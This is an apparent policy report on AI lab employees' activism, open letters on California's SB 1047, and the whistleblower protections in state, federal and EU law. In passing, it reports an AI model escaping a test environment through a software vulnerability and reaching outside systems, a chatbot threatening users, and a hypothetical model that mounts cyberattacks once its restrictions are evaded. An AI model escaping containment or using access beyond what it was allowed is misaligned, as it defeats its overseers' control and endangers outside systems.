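The most demanding critics want insiders to leave the labs rather than act as allies within them. *Do you work at an AI lab?*, an early forum post, asks staff at Anthropic, Google, Baidu, Microsoft, Hugging Face and Meta to quit, and warns that their consciences will not forgive them if they stay. At a protest outside OpenAI over its military contract, demonstrators chanted "Quit your job!" and chalked it on the street, according to Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine*.

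The fullest argument is in a forum post by Elmore (2025), *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*. She thinks it once made some sense for safety-minded people to join the labs, when they were small enough for a few employees to shape their culture. In her view, that ended when ChatGPT's success gave the companies a valuable product and a race to win, and the next two years proved that OpenAI's safety teams were expendable. She argues that one more idealist will not change the course of a company of a thousand people and is much more likely to be changed by it.

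She considers silence the greatest harm. Employees may have signed confidentiality agreements, and outsiders who want a job at a lab or have friends at one also keep quiet. She expects that if safety-minded staff left, almost nothing would change inside the companies, but the safety movement would speak more clearly.

Owen Cotton-Barratt answered in the same discussion that the advice was overstated and probably harmful. He suspected that wanting a job silences people in AI policy more than it does those who deal with the labs. In any case, he argued, this was a reason for only some people to keep their distance. Working at a lab, or having worked at one, also gives people expertise that outsiders recognise. Another participant, calebp, listed further reasons to stay, including being able to blow the whistle to governments.

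Cotton-Barratt and calebp have the stronger argument when the aim is to pass a law. A resignation attracts more attention than a signature, but if the worried staff all leave a lab, nobody there will report the next incident.

Current employees can also pressure their employers in ways that former ones cannot. In February 2026, more than 200 people at Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting Anthropic's refusal to let the US government use its models for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). The Pentagon was negotiating with Google and OpenAI at the time.

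Elmore has since given staff more credit. She told Shapira that some of Anthropic's moves seem designed to keep its employees believing in the company, and she suspects that its support for having the option to pause was one of them. If so, employees who doubt the company have some influence, though she could reply that they affect its statements without changing what it builds.

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, made a narrower demand in the summer of 2026, arguing that nobody at a frontier lab should be doing capabilities research, meaning work that makes models more powerful. He thinks even a lone halt would achieve something, because each person or lab that stops makes it easier for others to follow. Mowshowitz was not yet convinced, though he was much less sure than he had been two weeks earlier.

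Irving's argument also counters signatories' claim that only governments can slow the race. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reports that the most common criticism of Pacing the Frontier was that the signatories were asking Washington to stop work they could stop themselves. This criticism is unfair to a junior researcher, whose resignation would hardly slow one lab, but it is more reasonable when applied to the chief scientists and the chief executive who signed.

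### What a campaign gives up to keep lab staff

Elmore worries that people who need the labs' goodwill gradually stop opposing them. She compares it to a bank regulator who has an office in the bank, makes friends there and comes to feel like one of its employees. She thinks this has happened to Mowshowitz. By her account, when she asked him when he would write about Anthropic abandoning a set of safety commitments, he answered that he would do so once the company had "a minute to breathe". She saw the same partiality when the government made Anthropic suspend its Fable model. She had hoped that safety researchers would welcome the intervention, but many complained that officials had misunderstood the technical details. (They may have been right about the details.)

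A campaign could go the same way without anyone deciding it should. Its organisers might leave a demand out of one text because lab staff would not sign, leave it out of the next from habit, and eventually forget they had wanted it. This is plausible, but establishing it would require a case in which a campaign group dropped a demand to keep insiders who disliked it.

The closest thing to an example is the word "stop", which Mowshowitz believes would have lost Pacing the Frontier many signatures. But Soares proposed that wording after the statement came out, and there is no sign that an earlier draft included it. The statement was also the insiders' own, so leaving out a demand that many of them did not support represented their views fairly and did not commit any outside group to asking for less.

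The sponsor of SB 1047 gave up the proposed Frontier Models Division after Anthropic requested the change as a company, in its official position on the bill. A campaign may run a greater risk of capture when it courts a lab's management than when it courts the staff.

Encode AI is a limited counterexample. It signed ARI's letter two months after helping to organise the July statement, but that left little time for it to be captured, and it may have been unusually resistant given its record of opposing OpenAI.

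## Will employees back a bill their employer opposes?

California's SB 1047 is the best test so far of whether lab staff will publicly support a safety law their employer opposes. Encode AI, then called Encode Justice, was one of its three sponsors, which means it helped to draft and promote the bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, Elon Musk's xAI supported it, and Anthropic came to favour it after Wiener amended it, as Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story* recounts. Between June and September 2024, insiders published a letter to the companies about the right to criticise them, a letter attacking OpenAI's opposition to the bill, and a statement asking Governor Newsom to sign it.

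### The right-to-warn letter

The letter of 4 June 2024 did not mention SB 1047. Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, addressed the AI companies and asked them to make four commitments:

- not to make or enforce agreements that forbid staff to criticise the company over risks, and not to punish such criticism by interfering with pay or shares that a person has already earned;
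- to set up a process, anonymous in a way that staff can verify, for taking concerns to the company's board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with the right expertise;
- to support a culture of open criticism, in which current and former employees may also raise concerns in public as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

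Companies would give up the most under the last commitment, because they could no longer punish some leaks. The signatories limited it by accepting that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily, and that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process once one existed. Until then, they wanted to remain free to go to the public.

The signatories argued that the companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems that outsiders do not, have only weak duties to share it with governments, and have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. They said that as long as governments do not oversee the labs effectively, current and former employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account, but broad confidentiality agreements stop these employees from speaking. Ordinary whistleblower law mostly protects people who report illegal acts, and many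 of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated. They asked for nothing from legislators, but this gap in the law is a reason to want a bill like SB 1047. If a law forbids dangerous conduct, an employee who reports it is reporting something illegal, so whistleblower law is more likely to protect them.

Thirteen people signed, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Eight had already left their companies. Six of the eight gave their names, five from OpenAI (Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler) and Ramana Kumar from Google DeepMind. The other two, both from OpenAI, withheld their names even though the company could no longer fire them.

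Only one of the five current employees who signed, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, gave his name. The other four worked at OpenAI and signed anonymously. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter, which gave it a scientific authority that it might otherwise have lacked with six anonymous signatories.

The signatories began by affirming that AI could bring unprecedented benefits, and they did not accuse any particular company. But they wrote that they did not think the companies could "all be relied upon" to voluntarily share what they knew, and that the companies' internal governance would not be enough. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its partners made much the same charge against the whole industry in their letter to the Senate two years later. The signatories of the earlier letter, however, were insiders, and five of them still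 worked in the industry.

Kokotajlo was blunter outside the letter. In a statement quoted in Verma and Tiku's *Current and former AI employees warn of the technology's dangers*, he said he had lost hope that OpenAI would act responsibly. He thought OpenAI "and others" had adopted a "move fast and break things" approach to a technology that nobody understood well.

OpenAI's public reply was friendly but noncommittal. Its spokesperson Liz Bourgeois agreed that rigorous debate was crucial because the technology is so important. The company also said it was proud of its record of providing the most capable and safest AI systems, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI insiders warn of 'human extinction' risk from AI systems*. Neither remark addressed the four requests. A Google spokesperson declined to comment.

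Google employees had already protested in 2021, after the company fired the two leaders of its Ethical AI team, as The Markup notes. Unlike that protest, the 2024 letter concerned risks up to human extinction, and it came while California's legislature was considering a bill on them. Two weeks after the letter was published, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis for a hearing on the bill, *SB 1047* (2024), opened with a long quotation from the letter.

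### Kokotajlo and Saunders against OpenAI

OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 became public on 21 August. The next day, Saunders and Kokotajlo, two of the people who had signed the June letter by name, wrote to Newsom and the leaders of both houses of the legislature. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024), they explained that they had joined OpenAI to help make its systems safe and had resigned because they lost trust that it would develop them "safely, honestly, and responsibly". They were disappointed but not surprised by OpenAI's lobbying.

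They listed OpenAI's failings. The company had made departing staff sign away the right to criticise it or risk losing shares worth millions of dollars. It had released GPT-4 early in India, against its own safety procedures. It had supplied the technology for Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened users. It had claimed strict internal security despite a major breach, and had fired a colleague partly for raising security concerns. Prominent safety researchers had left, including the head of the team working on controlling AI smarter than people. None of this had caused a catastrophe, they wrote, but only because nobody had yet built a truly dangerous system.

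The rest of the letter took on OpenAI's arguments against the bill:

- OpenAI preferred federal rules. Saunders and Kokotajlo answered that the federal proposals it cited would not protect whistleblowers or stop a company from releasing a product that would foreseeably cause a catastrophe. Congress was in any case unwilling to pass meaningful rules, and could override California's law if it ever did.
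- OpenAI warned that developers would leave the state. It had made the same threat over the European Union's AI Act, they wrote, and had not carried it out. Moving would not help either, since the bill covered anyone doing business in California.
- The bill asked for little that was new. Developers, including OpenAI, had already accepted most of its requirements in voluntary commitments to the White House and at an international summit in Seoul. The main difference was that they would have to show the public that they were keeping their word, and would face consequences if they did not.

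They also recalled that their "former boss", Sam Altman, had repeatedly called for AI regulation, including in testimony to Congress, and now opposed it.

This is unusually severe, targeted criticism. Saunders and Kokotajlo contrasted OpenAI with Anthropic, which had raised specific objections, asked for changes and then judged the bill probably beneficial on balance, though the two disagreed with some of the changes Anthropic requested. They ended by hoping that OpenAI might still live up to its mission with suitable regulation.

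Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote that OpenAI's complaints did not seem to be made in good faith and accused it of fearmongering. These claims about motives are the weakest part of what they wrote, because motives are as hard to check here as in Elmore's criticism of lab staff.

OpenAI strongly rejected this account of its position. According to *Disappointed but not surprised*, its spokesperson pointed to AI bills in Congress that the company had endorsed and argued that frontier models should be regulated at the federal level, an argument the two had just tried to answer.

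The bill's supporters associated themselves with the letter. A copy dated the next day, *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047* (2024), appeared on the website that also carried the sponsors' press releases.

### The September statement

Newsom had until the end of September to decide on the bill. On 9 September more than a hundred current and former employees of frontier labs published a statement asking him to sign it.

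Its text is only a few sentences long. The signatories believed that the most powerful models might soon pose severe risks, such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and wider access to biological weapons. They considered it "feasible and appropriate" for frontier companies to test for such harms and put reasonable safeguards in place. They called the bill a meaningful step forward. They did not criticise any company or mention that several of their employers were lobbying for a veto.

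Sources differ on the number of signatures. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* gives 113, and Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* gives "around 120". The sponsors claimed more than 120 on the day of the veto, in Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action's *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). None of the three explains its figure. More people probably signed after the launch, as usually happens with open letters, and Axios may have rounded. The difference is too small to affect any conclusion here, but the breakdown by company is based on the count of 113.

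That breakdown comes from the *San Francisco Standard*, which Tech.co quotes. Thirty-seven signatories worked at companies that opposed the bill: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta. About a third of those who signed were contradicting their current employer. Tech.co counts the anonymous signatories separately, so the 37 apparently gave their names. Some of the anonymous signatories may also have worked at these companies.

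The remaining two thirds took smaller risks or none. Some had left the labs, including Hinton, who once worked at Google, and Kokotajlo and Saunders, who signed this statement too. So had Jan Leike, whose departure from OpenAI the August letter had cited. Others worked for companies that did not oppose the bill. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, was hardly defying his employer, although Anthropic's endorsement was hesitant. Its chief executive had written in August that some parts of the amended bill still seemed "concerning or ambiguous". Rob Keele, the head of legal at xAI, supported a bill that Musk had already endorsed.

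The 37 were especially useful to the campaign because opponents often described the bill as a plot by large AI companies to burden their smaller rivals. Astral Codex Ten argued that this claim made no sense when three of the largest companies were fighting the bill. Opponents could still make the accusation against signatories from Anthropic or xAI, whose employers might gain from a law they had helped to shape, but it hardly fits signatories from OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

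Opponents looked for conflicts of interest. Dan Hendrycks founded the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm sponsored the bill, and he also advised xAI on safety. According to the same blog, he gave away about $20 million of shares in an AI company after critics used them to discredit his lobbying.

The 37 signatories were a small share of their companies' staff. OpenAI then employed well over a thousand people and Google DeepMind at least a couple of thousand, so the signatories were roughly 1% of each. Meta had tens of thousands of employees, most of whom had nothing to do with frontier models, and its three signatories are too few for a percentage to mean much. The statement therefore doesn't show what the typical lab employee thought of SB 1047.

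But the other 99% did not necessarily oppose the bill. Many probably never saw the statement, had no view, or agreed with it but preferred not to say so publicly. The closest thing to a survey of them is a poll of Californians whose wording the bill's supporters and opponents had agreed on. Respondents favoured the bill by 62% to 25%, with strong support among tech workers, according to Astral Codex Ten. "Tech workers" is a broad category, though, and someone who maintains a shopping website has less to lose from a law on frontier models than someone who trains them.

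### Insiders who asked for a veto

Some insiders campaigned on the other side. An open letter to Newsom, *Please Veto Senate Bill 1047*, had 228 signatories by 16 September, most of them startup founders, investors, academics and policy analysts. Five identified themselves as employees of a frontier lab or its parent company:

- Lukasz Kaiser, a member of technical staff at OpenAI
- Kostas Tsiampouris, Michael Paskett and Jianfeng Chi of Meta
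- Matthew Persons, a senior software engineer at Google

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and the bill's best-known critic inside a lab, signed as a professor at New York University.

The signatories said that they supported thoughtful regulation but that this bill would stifle open-source AI, meaning models that anyone may download and modify, and discourage investment and small businesses. Signatories from outside the frontier labs elaborated in comments attached to the letter. Siddhartha Jain, a researcher at the chipmaker NVIDIA, wrote that open-source developers depend on models that large organisations train and give away, and that the bill would make giving them away far too risky. Surya Ganguli of Stanford wanted the state to regulate uses of AI instead. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, argued that because the bill required reasonable care, the safest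 way to avoid being sued would be to do what every other company does, so developers would stop trying new and possibly better safety methods.

The open-source argument was particularly relevant to Meta, which released the weights of its main models (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) so that others could build on them. This may explain why Meta's staff were more divided than OpenAI's or Google's. Three signed for the bill and three against, not counting LeCun, compared with 15 for and one against at OpenAI and 19 for and one against at Google. However, Persons gave his employer only as Google, which is far larger than Google DeepMind.

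The totals, 37 versus five or six, are poor evidence of opinion inside the labs. Employees who agreed with their company had little reason to sign anything when its lobbyists were already making the case. The organisers of the veto letter drew mainly on startups and universities, while the September statement was written for lab staff. The veto letter also generally gives a signatory's present job, so former lab employees, such as those who left to found a company, are counted on only one side of the comparison.

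All the lab employees who signed the veto letter agreed with their employers about the bill. No signatory listed an affiliation with Anthropic or xAI, so the letter provides no example of an employee publicly opposing a safety bill that their own company supported.

### What the three texts have in common, and what they do not

| | Right-to-warn letter, 4 June | Saunders and Kokotajlo, 22 August | SB 1047 statement, 9 September |
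|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 13 | 2 | 113, or about 120 by other counts |
| Current lab employees | 5 | None | At least 37, plus some at Anthropic and xAI |
| Anonymous signatories | 6 | None | Some |
| Addressed to | AI companies | The governor and legislative leaders | The governor |
| Request | Four commitments to staff | Pass SB 1047 | Sign SB 1047 |
| Criticism of companies | All of them, in measured terms | OpenAI by name, severely | None |

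The earlier texts were adversarial, and most of their signatories had left the companies they criticised. The September statement was mild, and many more current employees signed it, as we would expect if the case for sparing the industry is right. But other things changed besides tone, and they may have mattered more.

The size of the August letter does not show how many employees would back a bill, because it was a personal letter from two former colleagues and there is no sign that they invited anyone else to sign. The June letter made demands about how the signatories' own employers treated staff, which is awkward for a current employee to sign. The September letter, by contrast, asked a governor to sign a bill that had already passed both houses. An employee could tell a manager that this was a personal political opinion like any other.

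Four current OpenAI employees signed in June, all anonymously, and 15 signed in September, apparently by name. Signing in September was in some ways riskier, because it meant taking a position in an ongoing political fight in which their company had chosen the other side. The mild text and the safety of appearing in a list of a hundred names may both have made signing easier, but we cannot separate these causes with one case.

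Some evidence suggests that insiders don't always avoid the company of harsh critics. The September statement came out 18 days after Saunders and Kokotajlo, two of OpenAI's most prominent critics, had accused the company of bad faith. Both signed it, and so did 15 people who still worked there. However, Saunders and Kokotajlo were former colleagues who had criticised one company for particular acts. Nobody asked the 15 to sign beside an outside group that called every lab reckless, so it is unclear whether they would have.

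Current employees were also less willing to do more than sign. On the day of the veto, the sponsors offered reporters interviews with Cullen O'Keefe, Jeffrey Wu and Saunders, all of whom had left OpenAI. Former employees can talk to reporters about the company without being questioned about it at work, so it is not surprising that the campaign relied on them when it needed someone to speak.

Wiener, the leading figure in the campaign for SB 1047, spoke fairly gently of the labs. Even in response to the veto, he credited the large labs with "admirable commitments" to monitor risks, but pointed out that voluntary promises are not enforceable. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, another sponsor, was harsher, blaming the "deep pocketed tech industry" for the bill's defeat. The insiders had already signed by then, so her words could not have put them off.

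Some people objected to the campaign's allies. One was Dean Ball, who later joined OpenAI and signed Pacing the Frontier, but in 2024 was an outside commentator on AI policy with no employer to defy. In remarks that Astral Codex Ten reprinted after the veto, Ball worried that the safety movement would seek revenge by joining unions and campaigners against misinformation, and would become the "anti-AI" movement its opponents already accused it of being. He noted that Encode Justice had recruited more than a hundred members of the actors' union, some of whom supported the bill even though they dismissed the risk of catastrophe. He regarded the safety movement as a long-term friend of technological progress, and suggested splitting the bill into smaller parts, such as audits, transparency rules and whistleblower protections for lab employees. He was objecting to a broad coalition of people who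 distrust the industry, which campaigners who attack every lab are usually trying to build.

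## Is it campaign tone or contracts and law that keep employees silent?

Only about 1% of the staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind publicly backed SB 1047, and the campaigners' tone is just one possible reason. Employees who speak out may lose their jobs and a large part of their savings, and foreign employees may lose the right to live in the United States. If these risks are the main obstacle, a campaign would gain little by softening its language and more by winning a good whistleblower law.

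### The OpenAI exit agreements

OpenAI pays its staff partly in equity that they earn, or vest, over several years. In May 2024 journalists revealed that the company was pressing departing employees to sign very broad non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements or lose their vested equity. The agreements barred signers indefinitely from criticising OpenAI, even by repeating publicly known facts, according to Bullock and Arnold's *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (2025).

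Kokotajlo had refused to sign when he left that spring, which put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk. He then disclosed his refusal on LessWrong, and the group behind the right-to-warn letter formed afterwards, as AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* recounts. (AIWI is the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that advises lab staff.)

Once the terms became public, OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce them. It also dropped the non-disparagement terms from its standard exit papers and released former employees from them, except where the promise was mutual. The company gave way because of press coverage. The law had offered Kokotajlo "scant protection", according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), and it did not change, so another lab could write similar terms. A court might refuse to enforce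 them against a genuine whistleblower, but Bullock and Arnold point out that the threat of a lawsuit can be enough to keep someone quiet.

We know about Kokotajlo's choice because he refused to sign. Former colleagues who signed had promised not to criticise the company, so we can't infer from their silence before May 2024 what they thought of campaigners or safety laws.

Current employees also risk being fired. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said that her departure had nothing to do with those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that staff take such cases as a warning whatever the truth, because almost nobody could prove that the firing was retaliation. The disputed dismissals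 at OpenAI in October 2026, and the earlier firing that Saunders and Kokotajlo described in their letter to Newsom, probably have the same effect on current staff.

### Dangers that no law forbids

The United States has no single whistleblower law. Federal employees may report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but most private employees may safely report only particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud. California's general whistleblower statute matters most to lab staff, many of whom work there, and it protects reports of broken laws. Unlike most states, New York also protects reports of dangers under its labour law.

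In a new industry, these rules leave out much of what an employee might want to report. Bullock and Arnold compare AI with the file-sharing service Napster, which started in 1999. Courts took years to decide which such services were illegal, and by then others had appeared that used slightly different technology. Before the courts ruled, an engineer who wanted to report one of these services could not have known whether the law would protect the report.

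An OpenAI model broke out of a test environment by exploiting a previously unknown software vulnerability and reached Hugging Face's systems. Sayidali and colleagues conclude that an employee who had seen the risk beforehand and told a government body could not have pointed to a law that the company was breaking, and that it is unclear whether current law would have protected that employee.

Very broad whistleblower protection could let a disgruntled employee hand trade secrets to a competitor and claim it was a warning. Most proposals therefore limit who may receive a report, and few protect someone who goes to a journalist.

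### The clauses compared

The table compares SB 1047 as the legislature passed it with the law California adopted in its place, the main federal bill and the European rules.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (pending) | EU rules (in force) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Employees and officers, plus contractors and unpaid advisers working on critical risks | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Almost anyone who learns of a breach through work, including contractors and former staff |
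| What they may report | Breaches of the bill, or an unreasonable risk of critical harm even if no law forbids it | Breaches of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | AI-related breaches of federal law, poor responses to a substantial and specific danger, and lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI | Breaches of the EU's AI Act |
| To whom | The state attorney general or Labor Commissioner, or the company | The attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with power to investigate | Regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress, managers, or colleagues with power to act | The company or public authorities, and the public in some circumstances |
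| Remedy | A court order against retaliation | A court order while the case continues, and legal fees | Reinstatement, double back pay with interest, damages and legal costs | Varies by country, but must include interim relief and full compensation |
| Can a contract waive it? | No, an employer could not use job terms to block a report | No, a developer may not make or enforce a contract that blocks a report | No, and an arbitration agreement cannot delay a claim | No |

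California's SB 53 has the narrowest coverage of the four. Its new protection applies only to a "covered employee", someone whose job is to deal with the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models and notices something alarming is probably outside that definition. An earlier draft, as summarised by the bill-tracking service LegiPlex, would have let "an employee" use the company's anonymous internal reporting process. Late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025).

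The law also sets a high bar for danger. A "catastrophic risk" must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also contribute in one of three listed ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or what would be a serious crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
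- by escaping the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 makes some dangerous conduct illegal, which helps staff its own whistleblower clause doesn't cover. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. California's general whistleblower statute protects employees who report lawbreaking, so it covers any employee who reports a breach of these duties. This partly answers the right-to-warn letter's complaint that many of the dangers were still legal.

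Its procedures are also stronger than the remedies suggest. An employee who sues need only show that a protected report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished the employee anyway. A court considering a temporary order must weigh whether the firing would frighten other covered employees. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported, and share reports every quarter with directors and officers, except those a report accuses.

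There appears to be no public example of someone using these protections in the law's first 11 months. Someone may still have used them, because the law exempts employees' reports from public records requests. From 1 January 2027, the attorney general must publish yearly anonymised totals of the reports the office has reviewed. A low first total could mean that few employees qualify, that they distrust the process, or that they have had little to report.

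New York's RAISE Act apparently has no whistleblower clause, so employees there would rely on the state's general labour law. That law may suit them better than SB 53's clause, because it protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety without requiring 50 potential victims.

From August 2026, the European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive covers breaches of the AI Act. The EU's AI Office also runs a channel for reports about AI, the first of its kind. The directive lets people go public if they have reported a breach to the authorities and nobody has acted in time, or if they reasonably believe the public faces imminent danger. But it only protects reports of breaches, so an insider who wants to report a danger must still connect it to a duty in European law. Member states write the details into national law, and someone who works only in San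 Francisco would struggle to rely on the directive against an American employer.

### The federal bill

In 2025, Republican Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues, three of them Democrats, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S.1792). Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced the House version, H.R.3460. To be protected, an employee would need only a reasonable belief that the danger or violation they reported was real. An employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Secretary of Labor. If the Secretary had not decided within 180 days, the employee could sue in federal court and request a jury trial.

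The bill was still with the Senate committee on health, education, labor and pensions in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. That month Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democratic co-sponsor, offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of a vote.

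The bill has wide support outside the labs. In June 2025, 22 groups, including the National Whistleblower Center, Encode AI, the Tech Oversight Project and ARI, wrote to the chair of the Senate committee to back it, according to the Office of Senator Grassley. In remarks published by the Office of Senator Coons (2025), ARI's president, Brad Carson, argued that employees know firsthand about practices that could endanger the public. No frontier lab was among the 22, but Bullock and Arnold saw no substantial industry opposition at the time. They suggested this was because a company can comply simply by not punishing people.

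Labs and their allies have supported whistleblower protection in other bills. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it listed "clear whistleblower protections" among the bill's merits. Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Dean Ball, both usually wary of AI regulation, reacted favourably to the whistleblower proposals in an earlier draft. This is only weak evidence of how the labs would respond to the federal bill, because a narrow clause in a state bill is easier to support than one that covers every employee and lets them go to Congress.

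Insiders support Grassley's bill more openly. In December 2025, more than a dozen members of what they called the whistleblower community asked Congress not to override state AI laws. According to MacKenzie of ARI, the signatories included current and former lab employees, among them Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton and Todor Mihaylov Markov. They strongly supported the bill but said that Congress must never trade whistleblower protections for such an override. In the text published by Transparency International U.S. (2025), they also accused the industry actors seeking the override of consistently opposing federal legislation.

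The trade they feared was realistic. In June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a House draft that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft, the Great American AI Act, also included whistleblower protections. If Congress overrode SB 53, the duties that now make some concealment illegal could disappear, and a federal right to report illegal conduct would then protect employees less.

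The three frontier AI bills pending in December, by contrast, would leave stronger state laws in place. They could help whistleblowers indirectly by giving labs new federal duties, because Grassley's bill would protect employees who report violations of federal law. But unless Congress also passed Grassley's bill or put similar protection into the new law, those employees would still depend on the existing patchwork of protections.

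### What the federal bill leaves out

AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, a think tank, support Grassley's bill but want Congress to strengthen it. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) analyzed the bill clause by clause in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* and identified several gaps, two of which concern who may report and what they may report.

The bill protects a company's paid employees and independent contractors. Researchers at independent evaluation organisations often test a lab's model before release under an unpaid partnership. If they discover that the lab has misreported their results, the bill would not protect them against the lab, because it does not employ or pay them. Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone to whom a company has given access to a non-public system under a written agreement.

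They cite a precedent from finance. After the Enron scandal, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protected employees of public companies who reported fraud against shareholders. The Labor Department interpreted the law so narrowly that it dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010, and the Supreme Court later held that it also covered contractors' staff.

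The bill also protects reports of violations of federal law but not of state law, although the states have passed the main frontier AI laws. It would not protect a researcher who reported only that a lab had broken SB 53 or the RAISE Act, unless the report also concerned a serious danger. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to cover state AI laws and reports to state officials.

The clause on dangers is also a problem because it covers a "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger, whereas the law for federal employees covers the danger itself. An employee might therefore have to show both that the danger was real and that the company handled it badly. A company that had taken even a superficial step could argue that it had responded. Gitau and colleagues think courts would need years to settle what "appropriately" means.

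The remaining gaps concern the reasons people stay silent even when they have a legal right to speak:

- Equity. The bill promises double back pay but does not mention shares. By employees' own reports, the median engineer at Anthropic earns about $557,000 a year, with roughly half in equity. Doubling only the salary half would return about one year's normal pay, so the "double" would add almost no penalty.
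- Visas. An employer can withdraw its sponsorship of a foreign employee, who may then have to leave the country. The bill does not mention immigration status. Gitau and colleagues suggest letting such an employee stay and work while a complaint is pending.
- Agreements signed earlier. The bill would prevent a company from using a contract against a whistleblower, but it would not forbid the company to write an intimidating contract in the first place. Securities regulators do forbid contracts that discourage people from reporting to them.
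- Going public. The bill does not protect a report to the press or the public, even if the official channels have failed.

The last gap matters in Kokotajlo's case. If the bill had been law in 2024, OpenAI could not have used its exit agreement to stop him from reporting a serious danger to Congress or a regulator, or taken away his shares for doing so. But he wanted to be free to criticise the company in public, and neither the bill nor SB 53 would have protected that. Neither bans non-disparagement agreements as such, so a lab could still offer a departing employee money for a promise not to criticise it in a newspaper.

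### One hidden test result

Bullock and Arnold give a hypothetical example that shows where the laws differ. In a routine safety test, a lab finds that its newest model will plan and carry out cyberattacks if someone makes some effort to get around its restrictions. Evaluators think the attacks could cripple critical infrastructure and do tens of millions of dollars in damage. Under pressure from competitors, the lab adds safeguards that its staff believe are easy to defeat, releases the model and publicly misrepresents the test results. A researcher on the safety team in San Francisco then sends the real results to the state attorney general, and the company fires the researcher.

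Under 2024 law, the researcher's position would have been weak. It was not clear that the lab had broken any law, so California's general statute might not have applied.

Under SB 1047, the danger alone might not have been enough to protect the researcher, because the bill's threshold for cyberattacks on infrastructure was $500 million in damage. A better argument would have been that the lab had breached its own safety protocol, which the bill would have required it to follow. If so, the researcher could have asked a court to stop the retaliation.

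SB 53 would protect this researcher only for reporting the lab's false statements. The expected damage is far below $1 billion, and a model that attacks under a human hacker's close direction does not fit the second category of catastrophic risk, whatever the damage. But if the lab's published framework covers cyberattack tests, lying about whether the lab followed it breaks the law. The researcher could report that violation and would benefit from SB 53's rules on proof if the case went to court. A colleague on a product team who had seen the same results could report the violation under California's general statute, but neither employee could safely count on protection for reporting the danger itself.

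Grassley's bill sets no minimum for damage, and a model that could disable a power grid is plausibly a substantial and specific danger. The lab would reply that its safeguards were an appropriate response. The researcher would then have to argue that the safeguards were easy to defeat, which a lawyer would find difficult to prove without the lab's internal records. A researcher who won could get the job back with double the lost pay, but might have to argue with the company about unvested shares.

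If the researcher worked in one of the lab's European offices, they could argue that the lab had breached the AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful general models to test for serious risks and reduce them. If the authorities failed to act in time, the researcher could go to the press and keep legal protection. No American law or bill in the table would protect the researcher in that case.

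SB 53's whistleblower clause would not apply to a researcher at an outside evaluation group, and Grassley's bill probably would not either. SB 1047 might have applied, since it covered contractors and unpaid advisers who assessed critical risks.

### Where tone could still matter

The insider in this example discloses facts, which is much more than signatories of the employee statements in the last section had to do. Signing a public letter in favour of a bill reveals no company secret and is not a report, so whistleblower laws generally do not apply. California has older rules that forbid employers to control their employees' political activities, and these probably gave signatories there some protection, but they would not have helped a Google DeepMind employee in London.

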